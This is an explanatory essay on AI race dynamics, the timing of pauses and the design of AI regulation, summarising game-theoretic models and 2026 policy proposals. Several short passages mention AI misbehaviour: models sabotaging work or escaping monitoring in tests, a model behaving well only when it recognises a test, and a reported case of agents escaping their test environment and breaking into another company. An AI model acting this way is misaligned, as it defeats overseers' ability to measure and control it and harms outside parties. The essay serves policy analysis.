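The length of the pause matters too. A three-month pause at the start would leave the risk at 55 percent, so better research later would have much more risk left to reduce. The AI Futures Project also thinks that extra time is most valuable late in development, when smarter AI can help with safety research.

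Gan's results also complicate Bostrom's warning about an overhang. Suppose safety research achieves nothing, and after a 12-month pause the laboratory devotes half of its computing power, by then much larger, to capability research. An immediate pause still lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory spends less time at the most dangerous levels. But catching up could raise the risk if faster steps are more dangerous, a case that Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for.

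If research achieves nothing, slowing down without a pause raises the risk instead. Minimum computing shares then raise it by 5.4 points, and restricting AI research to older models raises it by 16.8 points, because both rules add state hazard.

### What a regulator can promise

Even with the 12-month pause that cuts the risk to 15 percent, the hazard would reach about 0.13 a month at the end, more than twice the risk ceiling.

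Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. The laboratory therefore needs knowledge of at least ln 57, or 4.05. If it used all its computing power for safety, it would gain 0.236 a month and need at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows. But if research is only a fraction *a* as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum is 17.2/*a* months. This exceeds 30 when *a* is below about 0.57, and then no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

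That limit is generous, because it leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original path a year late and puts all its spare computing power into safety. If productivity is exactly 0.69 of the assumed value, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. Gan's results don't settle whether any rule can keep both promises when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed value.

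A ceiling guarantees little even if companies obey it. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than the chance at full speed. The risk under Gan's plan is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on the total hazard over the period would control the risk more directly.

### Where the numbers come from

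The main inputs are the judgments of one forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. It supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent risk at full speed, the fall to 40 percent under a risk cap, and the one-year lead over China. The group said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI will develop and how hard alignment will be, and it offered the first three figures "for the sake of example".

The figure of 8.3 percent a month also rests on a guess rather than a measurement. Gan calculated it by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would produce the fall from 75 to 40 percent if computing power stood still. If the group had guessed 60 percent instead of 40, the same calculation would give 3.6 percent a month, and meeting the same ceiling would take at least 31.5 months. Only 30 months are available, so the two promises could not both be kept.

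Some results are less sensitive. Gan cites forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Starting from a lower risk does not change the 0.57 limit if the ceiling falls in proportion. If development takes 36 months instead of 18, the limit falls to 0.50.

The group's views can also change a lot in three months. In August 2026, its most bullish member gave even odds that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Gan's model does not use these forecasts of when such an AI will arrive.

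Better evidence would show how much a month of safety research reduces the danger and how much of that protection carries over to stronger models. Researchers can't count catastrophes, so they would need a substitute measure, such as how often a model tries to sabotage its work or escape monitoring in a test. They could record how much a year of safety research reduces these failures, then apply the same methods unchanged to a stronger model.

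At Gan's assumed productivity, a year of research at the usual share would cut failures by 64 percent. At 57 percent of that productivity, it would cut them by 45 percent. A model that failed 200 times at first would then fail about 71 times in the first case and 111 in the second, a large enough difference to detect. Researchers would find it harder to tell whether the tests reflect real danger. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only during tests, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much a month of delay improves safety.

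Such evidence could be very valuable to a regulator who wants to keep both promises. If the regulator can rule out only productivity below 0.69 of the assumed value, customers lose 13 percent of five years of service under Gan's plan. If it can rule out anything below the assumed value, they lose as little as 4.1 percent under a plan of the same kind.

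## AI races in which everyone bears the catastrophe

Developers racing to build AGI may risk a catastrophe that would also hurt the rivals who held back, whereas firms that rush to build a factory before a rival risk only their own money. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed that a shared danger may not be enough to make everyone careful. In their model, each team can give up safety for speed, and only the winner's level of safety affects the chance of disaster. Suppose that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as having the most skill instead of the least, and that each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If each team instead thought a rival's success half as good as its own, two teams would take every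 precaution. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow the race

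Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe may make no difference at all. Two countries or companies can each deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each side D. If it is safe, the side that deployed second, the follower, gets a share S of its value. The expected payoffs are

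leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both lines because the follower suffers it too. Subtracting one line from the other leaves

leader − follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I.

The catastrophe loss D does not affect the choice between leading and following, because each side bears it either way. Each side would therefore rather lead than follow once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. But the leader breaks even only when V reaches [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], and the two sides together break even only when V reaches [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π.

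Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. The table shows how much the AGI must be worth to pass each threshold.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each side | Leading beats following | The leader breaks even | Both sides together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $12.5 billion | $62.5 billion | $112.5 billion |
| $2 trillion | $12.5 billion | $512.5 billion | $1,012.5 billion |

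If the AGI is worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost each side $200 billion, the leader loses $10 billion on average and the follower loses $40 billion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", which is wider when the catastrophe is worse.

The prospect of a worse catastrophe can speed up the race if each developer thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 percent chance. If an unsafe AGI would cause it a loss of $200 billion, deploying first reduces its expected loss by $10 billion, enough to offset the whole cost of deployment. It would deploy an AGI of almost any value just to keep its rival from going first. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a limited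 disaster that reveals the danger, would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

Tan proposes two such changes. One is a penalty that only the leader pays. A developer would post a deposit before deployment and lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's formula, the developer loses the deposit only if the AGI is unsafe, so the deposit must be 2D, or $400 billion in the example, to prevent deployment until both sides together would break even. If deploying without a certificate always forfeited the deposit, $80 billion would be enough. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller one would still raise the threshold, and it could be large enough to deter deployments that risk disasters society would survive.

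The other change is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 44 percent of the AGI's value would raise the threshold for deployment to $112.5 billion. But with an equal split, neither side would want to pay the $10 billion cost of going first, even if the AGI were perfectly safe, much as the two oil companies each waited for the other to drill.

### What happens if one side holds back

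The catastrophe cancels out only if the rival will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. With the same figures, a first strike would have to be worth at least $62.5 billion, and that threshold rises with the damage a war would do. The AGI race would have the same threshold if holding back kept the rival from deploying.

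The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest. They begin with payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, but both do better if neither races than if both do.

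These payoffs leave out the shared catastrophe. Let x be each country's expected loss from it if either races, and assume for simplicity that x is the same whether one country races or both do.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −x |
| Race | 4 − x | 2 − x |
| Gain from racing | 1 − x | 2 |

If the rival is racing, the danger x cancels out and racing gains 2, as in Tan's model. If the rival is holding back, x counts against racing, and holding back is the better choice once x is above 1. Each country then wants to do whatever the other does, so mutual restraint and a race can both be stable.

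Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. According to Tan, they found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, the rival accelerates by default.

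Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but they think a country can influence its rival's choice. Suppose the rival will copy the country's choice with probability q and otherwise do the opposite. Holding back is then better if

q > 4/(5 + x).

If there were no danger of catastrophe, the country would need to be more than 80 percent confident that its rival would copy it. If x is 3, it needs to be only 50 percent confident. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect a large x, including that a country might go to war to stop a rival from getting AGI and that the winner might misuse it. They also doubt that winning would bring complete domination. Bostrom, by contrast, argues that safety research will go fastest once AGI exists.

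Some people in the AI race describe it as a coordination problem. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### Firms that can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms would stop without an agreement. Two firms advance at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. The danger is a step hazard, which ends once both have stopped, and a disaster would wipe out both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard rate rises to the rate at which a firm could raise its profits by advancing alone. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then have no reason to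 continue.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, and the hazard rate starts at 10 percent a year and grows at a rate of 40 percent. Both firms stop after about four years, when the hazard rate reaches 50 percent a year. By then, there is a 63 percent chance that the disaster has happened. This stopping point is far from safe because the firms consider only their own profits, not the harm to everyone else.

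Slow detection can remove the limit on racing. Until its rival notices, a firm that stops falls behind while the danger continues. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, advancing carries a hazard of 1 a year, so a disaster would arrive after a year on average. If a firm would take more than 15 years on average to detect that its rival had stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. If detection is faster and each firm trusts the other to respond sensibly, both eventually stop.

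Low trust is more damaging. Suppose each firm in the same example thinks there is only a one-in-twelve chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. The table shows what happens if both firms are in fact that kind.

| Average delay before a firm sees its rival stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Three years | Both may stop immediately, or both may race until disaster |
| One year | Both race until disaster |
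| Six months | The chance that both race until disaster is at most 89 percent |
| None | The chance that both race until disaster is at most 30 percent |

Cutting the delay from three years to one makes the outcome worse. When a firm can learn sooner that its rival has stopped, it loses less by racing until then, so a plan to stop at the same time no longer holds. A firm benefits from stopping first and relying on its rival to follow only when the delay is even shorter.

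The results also change if the danger is a state hazard that continues after both firms stop. A firm then weighs its gain from advancing against only the increase in danger. Suppose advancing raises annual profits by 40 percent and the annual hazard rate by 10 percentage points, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The firm stops if the hazard rate is already 10 percent a year but continues if it is already 30 percent, because a firm that will probably lose everything soon has less to protect.

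### Keeping pace with safety research

Real firms can slow down without stopping for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own progress and fall at rate β with its rival's.

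Suppose the hazard rate is λ whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, and firms discount future profits at rate r. If both start level with safety research, each dollar of current yearly profit is worth 1/[r − (α − β) + λ] when they race forever and 1/[r − g(α − β)] when they pace themselves to match safety research. Pacing is worth more if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

Below this cutoff, only racing can last, because either firm would gain by racing whatever its rival did. Above a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, only pacing can last. Between the two cutoffs, either can last.

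In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one-half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a dollar of current profit is worth 40 cents if both firms pace themselves and 34.5 cents if both race. But if a firm with a small lead slows down, and its rival catches up and keeps racing, the firm that slowed down gets only 34.0 cents. So both firms prefer pacing, but neither wants to slow down alone. At hazards above 1, a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does, because the leader's own speed determines the danger as long as it stays ahead.

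Faster safety research also helps. If it advanced at 80 percent of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.9 would rule out a permanent race.

Pacing is harder to start once the firms are well ahead of safety research. At a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would pause to let safety research catch up only if catching up took less than about six weeks. The limit is this short partly because the example discounts future profits at 300 percent a year, so the figure is not a forecast.

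Greater danger encourages firms to hold back in this model because a firm that slows down can lead its rival to slow down too, which reduces the total risk. Greater danger has no such effect in Tan's model, where holding back only changes which firm deploys.

### How people and language models race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how 338 participants, playing in pairs, behaved in a simplified race. In each round, a player could choose Safe and advance one step, or choose Unsafe, advance one and a half steps and earn more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front won a prize, but might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe,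 up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but there was no significant difference. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In an exploratory analysis, the rival's behavior mattered more. A participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but the evidence for this was weaker.

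Copying the rival makes some sense in this game because, as in the AGI race with a large shared danger, the better choice depends on what the rival does. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player facing a rival who always chooses Safe earns 59 points by always choosing Safe too, but 12 on average by always choosing Unsafe. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, the player earns 5.4 points by always choosing Safe and 6.8 by always choosing Unsafe.

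In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the results do not show whether a shared catastrophe restrains people. The stakes were also small, and the researchers looked for the effect of the rival's behavior only after their original predictions had failed.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) ran the same race with seven language models and added versions with three to five players. They first gave the models 41 test questions about the game. A model could recall the rules accurately and still make mistakes about the state of the race or its expected payoff. Supplying the correct arithmetic or changing the required answer format could change the models' later choices, even though the game was the same.

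Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to their rivals. Adding players had no consistent effect. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models, prompts and settings they tested. The choices of a model that misunderstands the game are poor evidence of how a company, or even a better-informed model, would behave in a real race.

### What rivals should be able to see

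More information can make an AI race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team knows the other's skill as well as its own, because a leader with a close rival cuts back on safety. But the teams choose their level of safety only once, so neither can reward the other for being careful.

Tan expects monitoring to help early on, when it can show that a rival is still far from being able to deploy AGI. Near the end it could increase the danger, because a country that learns its rival is about to win might deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a share of the prize for the follower. The deposit scheme also needs verification, since nobody can penalize uncertified deployment without checking the certificates.

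Companies can also hide progress by keeping their newest models internal. Fudenberg and Koh consider models that stay secret for a fixed time before release. In their example, a secret model earns nothing and poses no danger until its release, but it lets a company build a lead before its rival can respond. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing can last if the delay is no more than about seven months. At 0.6, the limit is about one month. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, even full transparency would not make pacing last, and if it is above the higher cutoff, pacing can last with any delay.

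Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, track their internal research. This would help only if rivals believed the evaluators' reports and could respond quickly. It might be safer for evaluators to report whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing exactly how close it is to AGI. Rivals would then learn about a breach in time to respond, but would have less reason to launch an unsafe system out of fear that they were about to lose. The reports would have to cover unreleased models, because a company could keep its public products within the agreed pace while racing in secret.

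## Keeping the ability to slow down, and waiting to regulate

A government that sees no reason to slow AI today may find one next year, but by then it may be unable to act. It would need experts who understand the newest models, information from the companies, a way to verify that rivals are also slowing down, and legal authority to stop a training run. These take years to put in place. The ability to slow AI later is therefore an option, and its price is what the government spends on preparation now.

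### What the ability is worth

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI will become dangerous in three years. It would then do $2 trillion of damage unless the government slowed it down, which would cost $400 billion in lost output. Preparing for a slowdown costs $10 billion now, and without that preparation a slowdown would come too late.

Slowing down today costs $400 billion for certain, while doing nothing costs $200 billion on average. Preparing now and slowing down only if the danger appears costs $50 billion on average, which is $150 billion less than doing nothing.

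That assumes a government that always uses its power when it should and never when it shouldn't. Let q be the chance that the danger is real, u the chance that the government acts if it is, and f the chance that it acts if it isn't. If H is the damage, C the cost of slowing down and K the cost of preparing, preparation is worth

q × u × (H − C) − (1 − q) × f × C − K.

| Chance of a slowdown if the danger is real | Chance of a slowdown if it is not | Value of preparing |
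|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 | $150 billion |
| 50 percent | 0 | $70 billion |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | $34 billion |
| 50 percent | 25 percent | −$20 billion |
| 0 | 0 | −$10 billion |

Better monitoring should raise u and lower f. Broader legal powers may raise both.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the fullest case for buying this option. They start from the possibility that within ten years AI will change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, but Winter and Bullock think its military uses will make some government oversight unavoidable. Governments need years to prepare for that oversight, so they want governments to start now and avoid heavy rules in the meantime.

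Under their plan, companies would report sensitive safety information to a federal office and publish the rest, and auditors would check it. Employees could report serious dangers without fear of retaliation, even if nobody had broken a law. The government would test models, hire more experts and perhaps keep a reserve of outside specialists to call on in an emergency. It would also help companies protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. If a foreign government stole a dangerous model, delaying its release would no longer keep it out of use.

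Most of this takes the companies little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

"Radical" refers to how much governments should be willing to spend. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95 percent chance of wasting the money because the stakes are so large. Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on how much damage the danger would do. In the example above, a 5 percent chance that preparation works is worth $8 billion, less than the $10 billion it costs. If the danger would do $20 trillion of damage, the same chance would be worth $98 billion.

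They also want rules that officials can change quickly. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. Updating the threshold would have required another bill, whereas an agency could have changed its own definition much faster.

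Winter and Bullock oppose both a moratorium on data centers and a treaty banning advanced AI, and think neither has a realistic chance of becoming law soon. Under their plan, a government would know when to slow AI, but the plan includes little that would let the government do so.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. They did not ask for a slowdown now, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

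American officials already had some power over individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models after officials found similar capabilities in it. The signers had in mind slowing every leading company at once, including those abroad, which is much harder than stopping one product.

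Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further that fall. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

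These measures would create an option to slow down, while the remaining two would slow AI immediately. One is a waiting period before companies can use a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the other is a limit on how fast the whole industry advances.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The wait lets evaluators find a flaw before the model influences its successor. It helps only if the tests can finish in time and somebody can extend the wait when the results are bad. Gan's calculations suggest that a month's delay can be valuable, but they depend on a guess about how fast safety research progresses.

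### The case against early laws

In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applies real options to the same problem and reaches a different conclusion. He argues that regulators also hold a real option, because they can act now or save their authority until they know more. A new rule has to be worth more than the flexibility it uses up. In the meantime, regulators can rely on consumer protection law, product recalls and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

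Waiting has this value only if laws are hard to undo, which Rinehart doesn't try to establish. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives some reasons to think they are. Procedures for changing regulations have become so burdensome that agencies often leave outdated rules in place. Early rules can also lock in early designs, and large companies can shape the rules to suit themselves. Dickinson would rely mainly on the general law of contract, fraud and injury, which courts can apply to new technologies case by case.

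General law works best when victims can identify who harmed them and the company can afford to pay. It offers little protection against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue it. Rinehart answers that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. But companies may not volunteer what they detect, so this supports the reporting rules that Winter and Bullock want. Both sides would postpone detailed regulation, and they disagree mainly about what to pay for while waiting.

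### Which is harder to undo

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma in a 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, a British royal commission in the early days of the car thought the worst problem cars would cause was dust from unpaved roads. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct, since better forecasting was unlikely to solve the problem.

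That advice applies to laws as well as to technologies. Suppose a law regulating an AI would cost $3 billion a year. There is a 30 percent chance that the AI is harmful, in which case it will do $9 billion of damage a year without the law. In two years, everyone will know whether it is harmful. If the law proves unnecessary, legislators will repeal it then, provided it can be repealed. If companies can't withdraw the AI, a law passed in two years will be too late to help. The table shows the better choice over ten years, ignoring discounting.

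| | Legislators can repeal the law | Legislators cannot repeal the law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can withdraw the AI | Wait, by $0.6 billion | Wait, by $17.4 billion |
| Companies cannot withdraw the AI | Pass the law now, by $13.8 billion | Wait, by $3 billion |

If only one of the two choices has permanent effects, that largely decides the question. If both do or neither does, the answer depends on which choice has the lower expected cost. Here, two years of the law cost $6 billion and two years without it cost $5.4 billion on average, so waiting is slightly better.

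Some laws and AI systems are easier to reverse than others. Anthropic could suspend its models because, unlike downloaded ones, they ran on computers it controlled. Federal statutes are hard to change, since Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count, but legislators can write an expiry date into a statute. Executive rules can disappear under a new president, as the proposed reporting rule did after President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI.

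A law that prevents other laws is also a commitment. In 2025 Congress considered barring the states from regulating AI for up to ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock objected that Congress would probably neither reverse such a ban nor replace the state laws with federal ones. People who oppose early AI laws because they are hard to undo should have the same concern about such a ban.

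The table also assumes that legislators will learn the truth. If the companies knew it but legislators never found out, the best choice would be to pass no law, at an average cost of $27 billion. If legislators learn the truth in two years and the AI can still be withdrawn, waiting costs $12.6 billion. A reporting rule that let legislators learn the truth in time would therefore be worth up to $14.4 billion. But strict laws can prevent learning, because if a ban keeps anyone from using a product, there may never be enough evidence to justify repealing the ban.

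### A limit that moves with the evidence

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) looks for a rule that works even if the regulator doesn't know how developers learn. In the model, a firm irreversibly advances a technology that may be beneficial or harmful. The firm is more willing than the regulator to take risks. Both learn as the technology develops, but the firm learns more.

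The best rule is a limit on the level of the technology, with no extra tax below it. The regulator raises the limit when its own evidence is reassuring and lowers it when the evidence is worrying. Below the limit, a firm can stop if its private information makes it want to, and a more cautious regulator with the same information would agree. At the limit, the firm must stop, however confident it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives the regulator a better worst-case result across all the ways the firm might learn.

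Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that a little learning can be worse than none. The worst case is a firm that becomes more confident that its technology is safe, but too slowly. Suppose the firm will continue if the chance that the technology is harmful is below 30 percent, while the regulator would want it below 10 percent. The chance starts at 29 percent, and if the technology is harmful, the harm has a 20 percent chance of becoming apparent each year. After one year with no sign of harm, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to 25 percent. If no harm appears, the firm continues through almost six years in which the regulator would want it to stop.

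The regulator also has no reason to break its promise. If the firm stops before reaching the limit, the regulator can infer that the technology has already gone far enough, so it won't offer looser terms to get the firm to resume. But the model assumes that there is only one firm and that the regulator can measure how advanced the firm's technology is, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* makes a less mathematical case for regular reviews. It builds on work by the law professor Jonathan Wiener, who compared regulation to a technology in 2004. Like other technologies, regulation can have side effects, such as companies changing their behavior to get around a rule.

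OpenAI's proposal raises both problems. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit also changes over time, but a regulator decides when to change it. Downes's criticism has some merit if developers decide for themselves when their safeguards are good enough.

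Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity as a measure for such limits. It shows how well a model predicts text before the training that turns it into a useful assistant, with lower values meaning better prediction. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of what comes next are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely possibilities.

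In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in reply and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but warned that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code.

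Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a perplexity limit, with a plausible range of 16 to 34. The true delay could be shorter, because companies would probably put more effort into the unrestricted kinds of training. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models.

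### Who would hold the power, and whether they would use it

Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents kept renewing it for more than 40 years. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their plan, citing a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use wartime powers to punish Anthropic over a contract. They note that a government might need to do some of the same things in a real crisis. In the earlier example, if a slowdown happens only half the time it is needed, preparation stops being worthwhile once the chance of a needless slowdown exceeds about 19 percent. Amodei's condition that officials follow a well-defined process before blocking a model would help keep that chance down.

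Another objection is that the leading companies will write rules that protect themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it. O'Callahan, who signed the July letter, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every other signer he knows is sincere. That is probably true, but a rule can protect large companies whatever its supporters intend, so its design matters more. Audits and licenses burden small companies most, whereas a limit on capability restricts the leaders first and lets others catch up.

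The option is also worthless if nobody will use it, as with Adner and Levinthal's managers, and competition makes people less willing to use it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), people building AI increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but no company can slow down alone without falling behind its competitors.

AI companies have briefly slowed their own development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier development after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without any such incident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial",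 because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If six weeks is a substantial sacrifice, these cases are only weak evidence that a government would slow the whole industry for a year while China continued.

Legislators could make a slowdown more likely by deciding in advance what would trigger it, such as a model repeatedly escaping monitoring in official tests. Winter and Bullock recommend such conditional rules. In the earlier example, raising the chance of a needed slowdown from 50 to 80 percent would be worth $48 billion. The trigger would cancel that gain if it also made a needless slowdown 13 percentage points more likely.
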